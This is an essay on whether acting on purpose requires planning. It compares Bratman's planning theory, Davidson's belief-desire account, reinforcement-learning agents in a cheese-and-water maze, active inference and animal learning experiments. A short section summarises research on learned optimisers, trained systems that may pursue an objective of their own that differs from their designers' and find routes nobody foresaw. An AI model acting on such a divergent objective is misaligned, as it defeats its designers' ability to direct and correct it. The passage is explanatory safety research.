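# Does intentional action require planning? Purposive behaviour in reactive and deliberative agents

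## What the question asks

A driver on her way home takes her usual turning without thinking about it, because her mind is on tomorrow's meeting. Philosophers of action disagree about whether she turned intentionally, that is, on purpose. Some agents choose by working out what their actions will lead to, while others respond to a situation as habit, skill or training has shaped them to. The driver can do both, but at the junction she only responded. If she still turned on purpose, then some intentional actions involve no looking ahead, which raises the question of whether an animal or a machine that never looks ahead could also act intentionally.

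If a woman takes her usual turning at a junction out of habit, nobody would say that she turned by accident. But suppose that tonight she had meant to stop at the pharmacy, which lies straight on, and she takes the usual turning anyway. The turning is then a slip, and she would say that she did not mean to do it. Whatever went on in her at the junction may have been the same on both evenings. The difference lies in how the turning related to what she was trying to do, and a theory of intentional action has to explain why that matters.

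The answer also depends on how the action is described. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work set the terms of the modern debate, held that the same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* repeats, someone turns on a light intentionally and thereby alerts a burglar without meaning to. Likewise, the driver may be driving home intentionally and wearing down her tyres unintentionally. It is less clear whether she takes the turning intentionally.

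The word "intentional" can mislead because philosophers of mind use "intentionality" for the power of mental states to be about something or to represent it, as a belief about dinosaurs does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing this with intention, which is one particular state of mind with a special role in bringing actions about. The word "aboutness" avoids the confusion. The driver's belief that the road is clear has aboutness, but it is not an intention. Whether acting on purpose requires any state with aboutness is one of the points in dispute, so a definition should not settle it in advance.

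The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something later, acting with some further intention, and doing something intentionally. The driver intended in the afternoon to go home, and she is turning the wheel with the intention of getting there. The puzzle is whether she is also taking the turning intentionally. On the approach that is now orthodox, intention is a mental state, and intentional action is, at its core, the carrying out of such a state. Some cases fit this approach less neatly. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. On one reading, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he intends only to pump. He still intends something, however, and a follower of the orthodox approach must explain what the driver intended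 at the junction.

### Three meanings of "plan"

One natural answer is that she needed a plan and had none. "Plan" can mean a process, a content or a commitment, so the claim that intentional action requires a plan can mean three different things.

As a process, planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences in advance. If intentional action required this, the driver's turn would not have been intentional, because she did not compare turning with going straight on. Many everyday acts would not be intentional either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can wave an arm intentionally without planning it beforehand. Mele (2005), in *Intention*, gives an example closer to the driver's. He unlocks his office door every morning out of habit, and he does it intentionally and intends to do it, but he normally has no need to decide. If he heard a fight inside,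 he might stop to consider. Someone who believes intentional action requires the process of planning could instead make a weaker claim, that the agent must be able to plan or must have planned at some time, as the driver perhaps did when she first looked up the route. But the arm and door examples don't support these claims about an agent's abilities and history.

A plan can also be a representation of what to do and how to do it, whether or not any planning produced it. Mele describes the content of an intention this way. The plan may have many steps, as when someone checks his bank account online by following a link and then typing an ID and a password, each step prompted by the information that he has finished the one before. At its simplest, it has a single element, such as a representation of one's pushing a window closed. On this reading the requirement is weak, and the driver may well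 meet it. Some philosophers reject even this weak requirement. They describe driving, jazz improvisation and conversation as "skilled coping", in which a person responds directly to the demands of the situation, and they argue that positing a separate representation for every small adjustment would be a clumsy and needlessly complex way to explain the skill.

Intending also requires commitment. Someone can have a plan in mind but only admire it, or even hope that nobody carries it out. On Mele's account, to intend the plan, a person must also be settled on executing it. In his example, Ed wants to return an insult more than he wants to refrain, and he expects from his past behaviour that he will. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he does not yet intend to retaliate. For Michael Bratman, who built a theory of intention on plans, the settled state also lasts and constrains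 later choices. For example, a person who has settled on a holiday in Daytona Beach stops weighing the alternatives and starts looking for a hotel.

If intentional action required a lasting commitment to that very action, the arm-waver's wave would again not count as intentional, since her intention may last no longer than the wave. The driver is a harder case because she was committed to getting home throughout the journey, but perhaps never to this particular turning. Whether she meets the requirement depends on whether commitment to a whole extends to its parts. An argument against one of the three claims does not refute the other two. For example, the office door case counts against the claim that intentional action requires a process of planning, but it does not show that Mele had no plan in his head.

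### Purposes, habits and two kinds of agent

Purposive behaviour is behaviour directed at an outcome, whether or not it counts as intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. Yet a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes such behaviour from what human beings do intentionally, like knitting a sweater or making a phone call. Someone can therefore accept that ants have purposes while denying that they act intentionally in the full sense. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who take intentional human action as their model find it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency.

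A reactive agent's present situation determines its action, without the agent computing any consequences. A deliberative agent compares possible actions by their predicted consequences before it acts. These definitions cover how an agent selects its actions but not how it came to select them that way. A reactive agent's responses may come from evolution, a designer or long experience of what its actions bring about.

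The most familiar case of the last kind is habit, a learned response that a situation triggers. Experimental psychologists use the word more strictly, for a response that no longer depends on the present value of its outcome. They check for it with the outcome-devaluation test, which Drummond and Niv (2024) describe: they spoil a reward after training and see whether the animal still works for it. The driver's turning is a habit in the everyday sense. Nobody could tell from watching her on an ordinary evening whether it is also one in the strict sense, because she might have gone straight on if the radio had reported a flood on her road.

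### Cheese and water

Reinforcement learning, the study in computer science of how agents learn from reward, offers a fully specified version of the contrast. An agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, and Kool et al. (2018) distinguish two broad strategies for finding a good one. A model-free learner gradually estimates the value of actions from experience, without predicting their consequences. A model-based learner acquires a world model, an internal structure that predicts how the environment changes and what rewards follow, and uses it to plan. Researchers commonly match the model-free strategy to habit and the model-based one to goal-directed control in animals and people, but this is a hypothesis about brains that the mathematics does not depend on.

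The standard model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

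Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new situation, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest number in the table for any action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one that uses the latest step. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update, so α = 0.5 moves the entry halfway to the new estimate.

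An agent starts at a point where going left leads to a room with cheese and going right leads to a room with water. Eating the cheese brings a reward of 10, drinking the water brings 6, and walking brings none. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of its size, so after enough practice the reactive agent's stored values at the start are 9 for left and 5.4 for right. A planner with an accurate world model calculates the same two values again on each trip. Both agents go left every time, so an observer who sees only their movements cannot tell them apart.

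Then the cheese becomes worthless. If we tell the planner this, it changes the reward for cheese in its model from 10 to 0, recalculates the values as 0 for left and 5.4 for right, and immediately goes right, without having to taste the bad cheese. The table learner can't use this information, because its entry for going left is just the number 9, with no record of how that value came about. Suppose the learner is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest stored value, and that α = 0.5. Its table then changes as follows.

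| | Eating, in the cheese room | Left, at the start | Right, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 9 | 5.4 |
| After the first trip | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |
| After the second trip | 2.5 | 6.75 | 5.4 |
| After the third trip | 1.25 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The value of left does not change on the first trip because the agent updates it on entering the room, when the entry for eating is still 10. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9, which is zero. The agent then eats, receives nothing and cuts the entry for eating to 5. On the second trip, the error is 0.9 × 5 − 9, or −4.5, and the agent adds half of that to the value of left, which falls to 6.75. The third trip lowers it to 4.5, below the value of right, so the agent goes right on the fourth trip, after going left three more times for cheese that was worth nothing.

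From then on the greedy learner always goes right, even if the cheese becomes good again, because it never goes left to find out. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges on the best possible values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rates shrink suitably. Under those conditions, and in a world whose rules stay the same, a table learner eventually chooses as well as a perfect planner without building a map.

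If learning is now switched off (α = 0), the table keeps its values of 9 and 5.4, and the agent always goes left. Does it go left in order to get the cheese? The entry for left reached 9 only because of earlier cheese rewards. But nothing in the agent represents cheese when it chooses, and it will keep going left however often it finds no cheese there.

The line between the two kinds of learner is less sharp than it looks in the example. Watkins and Dayan called the division an apparent dichotomy and pointed to a continuum, because a learner that remembers its past steps can use them more than once. If the table learner records its first disappointing trip and runs the update on that record twice more before setting out again, the value of left falls to 4.5 without the agent moving, and it goes right on its next trip. Reusing a remembered trip in this way is already a little like working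 out what would happen on the next one.

Five positions give different accounts of the driver and the table learner. Planning theorists, most prominently Bratman, tie intention to the capacity to settle on plans and use them to coordinate one's conduct over time. An agent without this capacity may pursue outcomes but lacks the kind of intentions planners have. Davidson and those who build on him require a represented goal, in the simplest version a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. This representation must cause the behaviour in the right way but need not result from planning. In the action under way, Anscombe's followers focus on the agent's own grasp of what she is doing and why, while philosophers of skilled coping focus on her trained responsiveness to the situation. Both groups hold that no prior plan is needed. Other theorists trace purpose to the feedback that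 corrects a behaviour, the function it serves or the training that shaped it. Daniel Dennett and others who attribute goals on the basis of patterns of behaviour hold that an agent has a goal when ascribing that goal to it makes its behaviour reliably predictable, whatever its internal mechanism.

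## The view that intention requires planning

The best reason for tying intention to planning is that it is hard to see how an agent could be set on one outcome without representing the alternatives. A ball rolling down a hill is heading for the valley, but it is not set on getting there. A walker who is set on reaching the valley could have stayed on the ridge, can tell the two outcomes apart, and has chosen the valley. In the cheese-and-water maze, the table learner has only two stored numbers to go on, whereas the planner stops going left once it learns that the cheese is worthless, as we would expect of an agent that was going there for the cheese.

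This argument requires an agent that can compare possible futures. Bratman's theory also requires the agent to settle on a course of action, which the planner in the maze never does. It recalculates its two values on every trip and keeps to its choice only because the calculation would give the same result again.

### Settling a question

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people settle what to do in advance, sometimes even when their desires and beliefs make several options equally attractive. A desire alone can't settle what someone will do. A man can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinctive state of mind and not a combination of desires and beliefs.

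Suppose the driver decides at lunch to stop at the pharmacy after work. She no longer weighs the pharmacy against going straight home. Her plan is still partial, because she has not chosen a route or thought about parking. She has to work out these means in time for the plan to remain workable. The plan also narrows her options. If a colleague suggests a drink that would last until after the pharmacy closes, she can decline without comparing the two evenings in detail. She does not reconsider the plan at every traffic light, although news of a flood might make her do so.

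The options an agent must rule out depend on how detailed her plan is. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to buy a book. Spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but it need not conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, because she could use a credit card. An agent who plans in too much detail too early therefore excludes options when she may not yet know enough to choose well.

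People often stick to a plan without deliberating about whether to. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises such cases, in which a person's habits govern when she reopens a question. A plan would save her no thought if she had to work out at each moment whether to keep to it. So even on the planning theory, much of what makes someone a planner is habit.

A plan also connects a person's choices across time in a way that separate good decisions do not. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. The young man regards the two values as impossible to compare. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight, each choice may express something he cares about, and he may be governing himself well on both occasions. But his choices lack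 the connection that a plan would have given them, so on Bratman's account he governs himself less fully over time.

Bratman treats planning agents as a special kind of purposive agent, so agents without plans can still have purposes. A cat stalking a bird can be trying to catch it even if the cat cannot settle today what it will do tomorrow. Bratman also holds that "almost all" of our intentional activity belongs to planned activity that extends over time, which leaves room for exceptions. In a footnote to the 1984 paper, he considers a possible exception, in which someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you reach up and catch it. He thinks you catch it intentionally, but perhaps without an intention to do anything, and he leaves the case unresolved.

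### One player, two targets

Bratman uses three versions of a video game to argue against what he calls the Simple View. On this view, which seems natural, anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it.

In the simplest version, a skilled player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally and, on the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit it. In the next version, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He was trying equally hard to hit each target, so if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2. This is still consistent with the Simple View, since people often fail to do what they intend.

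The Simple View runs into trouble when the machines are linked so that they shut down if both missiles are about to strike. The player knows that he cannot hit both targets, but he plays both games because two attempts give him a better chance of a reward. He hits target 1, again by skill and in the way he was trying to. If the Simple View is right, he intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2 as well. He would then have intended two things that he knew he could not both do, like the man who intends to play basketball and finish his paper. Yet his strategy is reasonable. Bratman infers that the player intended neither hit, and so hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. He may instead have intended to try for each target, or to hit each one if he could.

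A defender of the Simple View can reply that the player intentionally hit only *one of the two targets*, which he certainly intended to do. Bratman answers that each target separately guided the attempt to hit it, and that the attempt on target 1 ended because the player saw that he had hit that very target. This seems right, since someone firing a single shot at a pair of targets would be in a different position.

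A better reply is to accept that the player has both intentions and deny that this is irrational. Consistency among intentions is normally desirable, but the prospect of a reward may justify giving it up here. Bratman responds that the player needs only to try for each target, and can do that without intending to hit either. A defender of the Simple View may object that this trying looks much like intending, since the player aims at target 1, corrects his aim by looking at it and stops when he has hit it. The two sides mean different things by "intention". If an intention is whatever state guides the player's movements, the linked machines are not a counterexample to the Simple View. If it is a state that has to fit with the rest of a person's plans, the player should not have both intentions.

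In this dispute, Ezio Di Nucci offers examples of routine actions, such as shifting gears while driving, that a person seems to do intentionally without specifically intending to do them. Hugh McCann replies in *The Simple View again* that it is not at all obvious that these examples violate the Simple View. He adds that they do not bear directly on Bratman's worry about rationality, since a driver shifting gears is not attempting something she thinks she cannot do.

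Bratman himself gives an example similar to the driver's turning. A basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. Because he is skilled, he can plan the shot and need not plan the stop. Bratman thinks the player may still stop on that foot intentionally, and says that doing so lies within the "motivational potential" of the intention to shoot. The term marks what a person can do intentionally in carrying out an intention, but as Bratman acknowledges, it does not explain why those acts are intentional.

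In the same way, the driver could intend to drive home and take the turning intentionally without intending to take it. But Bratman adds that the verdict is clearest when the player notices what his foot is doing and has a reason to care, for instance because he has recently injured it. The driver does not notice what she is doing, because she is thinking about tomorrow's meeting. Bratman's theory leaves open whether she turned intentionally.

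### Plans for a machine that runs out of time

Bratman worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two researchers in artificial intelligence, to turn the theory into an outline for a machine. They started from the point that thinking takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. An agent that always looked for the best possible action might therefore reach a decision based on outdated information.

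Researchers call this outline a belief-desire-intention design because it stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. It also has a library of plans, which are recipes for getting things done. The library and the store of intentions match two of the meanings of "plan". A recipe in the library is plan content, while a plan in the store of intentions is also a commitment, because the agent has adopted it.

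The agent acts on a partial plan and fills it in as it goes. For example, an agent may have adopted a plan to read a certain book today. A means-end reasoner generates ways to get the book, such as borrowing it from the library or buying it at a shop. An opportunity analyser generates options when the surroundings change. All these options go through a compatibility filter, which by default removes those that conflict with what the agent already intends. The agent deliberates only about the remaining options, and the result becomes a new intention.

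An agent that could never override its own filter would be fanatically committed to its plans. The design therefore includes an override, which can send an option that conflicts with those plans to deliberation if it looks important enough. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. The override puts the concert back on the list of options, but deliberation may still favour New York.

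Setting the override's sensitivity is difficult. If it is too sensitive, the agent keeps interrupting itself to consider options it then rejects. If it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses opportunities it would have taken had it thought about them. Bratman and colleagues did not specify how the override should work. Cariani points out that it must require less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override can therefore only approximate the result of deliberation.

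The design shows what settled intentions are good for, but as Cariani notes, an agent with enough computing power for its task would not need a separate filter. It could reconsider everything at every moment and still act well. Such an agent might still want commitments so that others could rely on it, but it would be strange to conclude that it did nothing on purpose merely because it never had to limit its deliberation. Commitment in Bratman's sense looks more like something that limited agents with busy lives need than a condition for having an aim at all.

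The philosopher John Pollock made planning more central than Bratman did. In *Planning Agents*, he holds that the essence of a rational agent is the ability to make and execute plans. Such an agent needs knowledge of the world mainly in order to plan. Pollock does not consider learning essential, because a machine that reasons well enough from what it perceives could acquire the same general knowledge as one that runs a learning program.

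Pollock set a demanding standard for planning. Most planning programs of his day relied on a human programmer to list the available actions beforehand, with their preconditions and effects. To feed a cat, for example, one opens a can, fills a bowl and puts it in front of the cat. This fails if the cat is comatose, chasing a mouse or frightened by the dishwasher, and there is no end to such exceptions. Human planners consider only the exceptions that seem likely and relevant. Pollock complained that the programmer had already done that thinking for these programs, and had more or less solved the problem before the machine began. By his standard, a program can search through possible plans and still leave most of the foresight to its programmer.

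Pollock's plans leave many details to skill. A man who plans to make an espresso decides to walk to the kitchen, but he places his feet as he goes, in response to obstacles and his sense of balance. Pollock's claim is therefore about the agent and does not require a plan for every movement. It has to be read this way because planning is itself an act. If every act needed a prior plan, planning would need one too, as Gilbert Ryle objected. Pollock also limits the claim to rational agents. He counts anything that acts on the world as an agent, so a reactive agent might act, and even pursue an outcome, without being rational in his sense.

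### Working backwards from a goal

In neuroscience, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) express a requirement of this kind mathematically in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. They use active inference, a theory on which an agent acts so as to avoid surprising observations, to distinguish three grades of behaviour. Reactive behaviour, such as that of a thermostat or a table learner, involves no anticipation of what an action will lead to. A "sentient" agent predicts what it will observe if it acts in one way or another, though the term does not imply that it feels anything. An "intentional" agent also has an intended end state and works backwards from it to decide what to do now. On their account, insects might reach the sentient grade and mammals the intentional one.

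The intentional agent chooses a course of action u with probability

P(u) = σ(−G − H)

The softmax function σ turns scores into probabilities, so that actions with lower scores become more likely. G is the expected free energy, the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how much the agent's predicted observations differ from its preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be in the states it expects to reach. A sentient agent uses G alone. H adds a penalty to any action that would take the agent off every path to its intended state.

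If two moves have G-values of 1 and 2, the agent using G alone makes the move with the lower value about 73 per cent of the time. If that move leads to a dead end and H adds 5 to its value, the agent makes it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The agent uses backward induction to find the dead ends. Suppose there are five rooms in a row, with the agent in room 2 and room 5 as its intended state. The agent starts with a set containing only room 5 and adds every room from which it could get there in one step, which gives rooms 4 and 5. Repeating this adds room 3 and then room 2. The agent is therefore three steps from room 5, and its next step must take it into the set as it was before it added room 2, which means moving to room 3. H penalises a step back into room 1. The calculation is fast because the agent needs to know only which rooms it can reach from which, not how good each one is.

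Friston and colleagues first tested this in a simulated version of the video game Pong. They modelled it on a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish controlled a paddle and received either unpredictable noise or no signal after a miss. In a box of 5 by 6 squares, an agent with G alone missed the ball for the first 150 time steps, then began to return it in rallies of up to seven hits. It did so without any reward, because it had learned that misses led to ambiguous observations and it avoided them. In a wider and lower box of 8 by 4 squares, where it had to move the paddle earlier, its rallies lasted four hits at most. When the researchers made the states in which the paddle hits the ball into intended states, the agent sustained rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after about three minutes.

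The neurons in the dish never played that well, so Friston and colleagues suggest that their behaviour was sentient but not intentional. This inference is weak because the neurons may work differently from a simulated agent without H, even though the two play about equally well. A culture of neurons might also have an aim and be bad at Pong.

In the other simulations, the agent had a target to reach. In a maze, it explored for 256 steps and then received a target location. With a strong aversion to forbidden squares, it found a permitted route of about 20 steps, but with a weak aversion it took a short cut across one of them. The clearest comparison came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges objects on towers to match a target. This version had four balls and three towers, which allow 360 arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves for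 each. The agent with G alone solved only those that needed four moves or fewer. The agent with H solved them all, including some that needed eight moves or more. Both agents evaluated predicted observations only for their next move, but the second also used backward induction to identify which next moves still left a way to the target.

Working backwards from a known goal is clearly an efficient way to reach it, but the authors only stipulate that this is what makes behaviour intentional. They say openly that they chose definitions to fit their mathematics. One result is that a baby cannot act intentionally, "by definition", because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of the world. The simulations did not test this definition, so they give no reason to doubt that a baby reaching for a rattle does so on purpose.

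Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain either sentient or intentional behaviour. This seems to hold only for model-free learning, the kind they use to illustrate reactive behaviour. A model-based learner also predicts the consequences of its actions. They acknowledge this towards the end of the paper, where the remaining difference is that the learner's goal is a reward rather than an intended state. In the row of rooms, this difference has little effect on behaviour. If entering room 5 earns a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, a model-based learner working backwards values the step from room 4 to room 5 at 10, from room 3 to room 4 at 9, and from room 2 to room 3 at 8.1. Stepping from room 2 back to room 1 is worth only about 6.6, so the learner goes to room 3, as the agent with H does.

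H works rather like Bratman's filter, since both remove options that don't fit an end the agent already has. But the agent with H repeats its calculation at every step, and nothing in it resists reconsideration. It plans towards a goal, which is enough for Friston and colleagues, but it lacks the kind of commitment Bratman had in mind.

### Search as the mark of a machine's own objective

A similar requirement entered AI safety through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. They argued that a trained system has an objective of its own, which might differ from the one its designers trained it on, only if it is an optimiser. An optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that it represents itself. A bottle cap is very good at keeping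 water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues called an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser.

The definition picks out a real danger, since a system that searches for ways to reach the wrong goal may find some that nobody foresaw. However, it leaves out trained heuristics. Training could give a network thousands of responses, each suited to a different situation, which together bring about the same result repeatedly despite obstacles. If the network runs no search, it has no objective of its own on this definition, although it could still harm a person in its way. It is also hard to say how simple a process can be and still count as search. Even the table learner looks through its stored values for two actions and takes the higher, which is a search of sorts. And because training, not a programmer, determines how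 a network works internally, one may have to examine its internals to find out whether it plans.

### Does the intention come first?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an anonymised abstract for a conference of philosophers and psychologists, uses reinforcement learning to object to Bratman. It attributes to him the view that an agent first forms an intention, which ends its deliberation about what to do, and then plans how to do it. In model-based reinforcement learning, however, planning *is* deliberation, since the agent chooses by simulating outcomes. It considers means and ends together, down to the arm movement it would use to pick up a drink. An intention could then at best arise alongside the planning, not before it.

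The evidence comes from tasks in which people make two choices in a row, and the first affects which options they are likely to have for the second. If a person's first choice changes with those likelihoods and what the later options are worth, she is probably using a model of the task. People often choose this way.

This shows that working out consequences can come before an intention, but Bratman can agree, since deliberation produces intentions in his design with Israel and Pollack. He uses "planning" to include filling in a plan after adopting it, while the abstract uses the word for the simulation that leads to a choice. The two claims conflict only if nothing remains to work out once the agent has chosen. That may well be so in a task of two quick choices, but a person who has decided to read a certain book today still has to work out how to get a copy.

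More radically, an agent might do without intentions by only ever deciding what to do next. Its long projects would hold together because the rewards it pursues stay the same from day to day. The planner in the maze could keep going left for a year without ever intending to go left the next day. But this works only while one option remains better than the others. If two options are equally good, or too different for the agent to rank, small changes in how they appear can make it switch back and forth. Like Sartre's young man, it may then abandon each project for the other before finishing either.

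## The view that a represented goal is enough

The planner in the maze never settles on anything, but it goes left because it predicts it will find cheese there. Many philosophers think that acting on purpose requires little more than this. On their view, the agent must represent a goal and take its action to be a way of reaching it, and it must act because of both. The view owes most to a 1963 essay that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers were sure that a person's reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

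### A reason that is also a cause

Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason for the action. A cook who adds sage to a stew, for instance, wants to improve its taste and believes that sage will do so. The attitude can be anything from a lasting sense of duty to a passing whim. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even when he gives in.

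A man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet be exercising only to please his wife. Davidson argued that his wish to lose weight is the reason he exercises only if it causes him to exercise. Some of Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we understand why a driver raised his arm once we see that he was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that a driver might be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and still raise his arm for some other reason. If he was waving to a friend, the pattern is present but does not explain why he raised his arm.

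None of this requires deliberation. In a 1978 essay, Davidson wrote that people do not reason every time they act intentionally. The cook only needs attitudes from which she *could* have reasoned, given the time, that adding sage was desirable. She needs no earlier intention either, because people often act intentionally without having formed one. Davidson thought that standing purposes and habits direct a longer activity such as driving, and that noticing his turn coming up may be enough to prompt the driver to signal.

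This seems to fit the driver on her way home, who wants to get home and believes that the turning leads there. But on the evening when she means to stop at the pharmacy, she still wants to get home eventually and has the same belief about the turning, so she has a primary reason for her mistaken turn too. A follower of Davidson could say that only the ordinary turn is intentional, because her desire to get home caused it, whereas habit alone caused the mistaken one. That may be false. Drummond and Niv describe goal-directed action as effortful and suggest that habits may take over when a person's mind is occupied, as when people take a wrong turn towards an old address. If habit alone moved the driver on both evenings, she did not turn intentionally on either, even though the ordinary turn was sensible.

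Davidson later decided that his 1963 essay had left out intending as a state in its own right, since someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. He then saw no reason to deny that the same state is present when people do act. Someone writing the word "action", for example, already intends to write the whole word while forming the first letter. Davidson concluded that something like this must be present in any intentional action that takes much time or involves preparatory steps. That brings him closer to Bratman, although an intention of this sort may last only as long as it takes to write a word.

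### Causing an action in the wrong way

A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire and belief caused the death, yet it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally. Davidson took this case from a colleague, Daniel Bennett, and added his own case of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief matched the movement and caused it, but he did not let go on purpose.

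The desire and belief must therefore cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. For this reason Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, reads the 1963 essay as giving only necessary conditions for intentional action. He mentions a possible repair that treats the two cases separately, on the grounds that the gunman's success did not come about according to his plan and the climber did not guide his hand as it opened. This repair requires the gunman to have a plan in the sense of representing how his shot is to kill. But he could have this representation without working anything out, for instance because someone taught him how to shoot.

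### Testing for a belief and a desire

Davidson would not have applied his account to rats. Colin Allen reports in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* that Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that this concept requires the ability to interpret speech. Others still explain action by belief and desire but do not require language. Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, starts from the idea that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. The animal need not know why its method works, just as for centuries most human beliefs about how to bring things about rested only on past success.

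Suppose an animal calls out whenever it sees a dark patch against a clear sky. The sight may simply trigger the call. But suppose dozens of other sights, sounds and smells also trigger it, and all they have in common is that each is evidence of a predator nearby. Bennett argues that the simplest explanation is then that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby and calls to keep its companions safe.

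In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed an experimental test for intentional action, which they defended in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They called an animal's act "intentional" if mental states that are about something explain it. They would explain an act this way only if experiments showed that it depended on both a belief that the act causes a certain outcome and a current desire for that outcome. An experimenter can change the desire by altering the animal's bodily state or spoiling the outcome, and the belief by altering what the act brings about. If the belief and desire explain the act, the behaviour should change to match.

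Making an animal thirsty may not be enough to change what it desires. The online essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes an experiment in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty and not hungry. Thirst changed what the rats worked for only if they had already had the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. Otherwise they behaved as if they did not know that sugar water is especially good when thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter who was unaware of this would wrongly conclude that desire had nothing to do with the rats' behaviour.

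### The pigeon that kept starting again

An experimenter can test for the belief with an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it refrains from a certain act. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. Then pecking began to cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing. Because food no longer followed the signal, the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food returned, and the pecking started again. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely.

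If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, the trials on which it held back and was fed should have weakened that belief. Instead, those trials led it to peck again. The bird had apparently learned that the signal goes with food, and it pecked because of that. It may even have represented the food, but it was not pecking in order to get it. To have a goal in the sense that matters here, an animal must also connect the goal with what it is doing.

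Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal on such a schedule might still hold a reasonable belief. For example, chicks that approached a food bowl on an omission schedule still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this does not explain the cycles, in which success at holding back restores the useless act. Their answer is persuasive for the pigeon, because its occasional meals came from not pecking.

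Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. When an animal's behaviour does not change, either the animal lacks the belief and desire or the experimenter has failed to alter them, as the thirsty rats show. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and said they had never claimed any single test was decisive.

The two sides disagreed more deeply about evolution. Allen and Bekoff wanted to give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They also thought that behaviour that failed the test might still be evidence of a state that is about something, as with the "cognitive map" of a bee. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution can make behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings even if no belief or desire lies behind it, so one has to observe the animal where its acts no longer have their usual consequences. They also insisted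 that some behaviour must be able to fail the test. Sunflowers turn towards the light and mimosas respond to touch, and if nothing could count against explaining these movements by beliefs and desires, we would learn little from explaining a cat's behaviour that way.

In his own paper, Allen compares the study of aboutness with the early study of gold. If chemists had defined gold by its colour and hardness before comparing many samples, they would have prejudged what gold is, and psychologists could make the same mistake about belief. This is a good reason not to treat Heyes and Dickinson's criteria as a definition, but it does not justify abandoning them, since the early chemists also needed tests to tell gold from other yellow metals.

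### Doing what is reasonable, or doing it because it seems so

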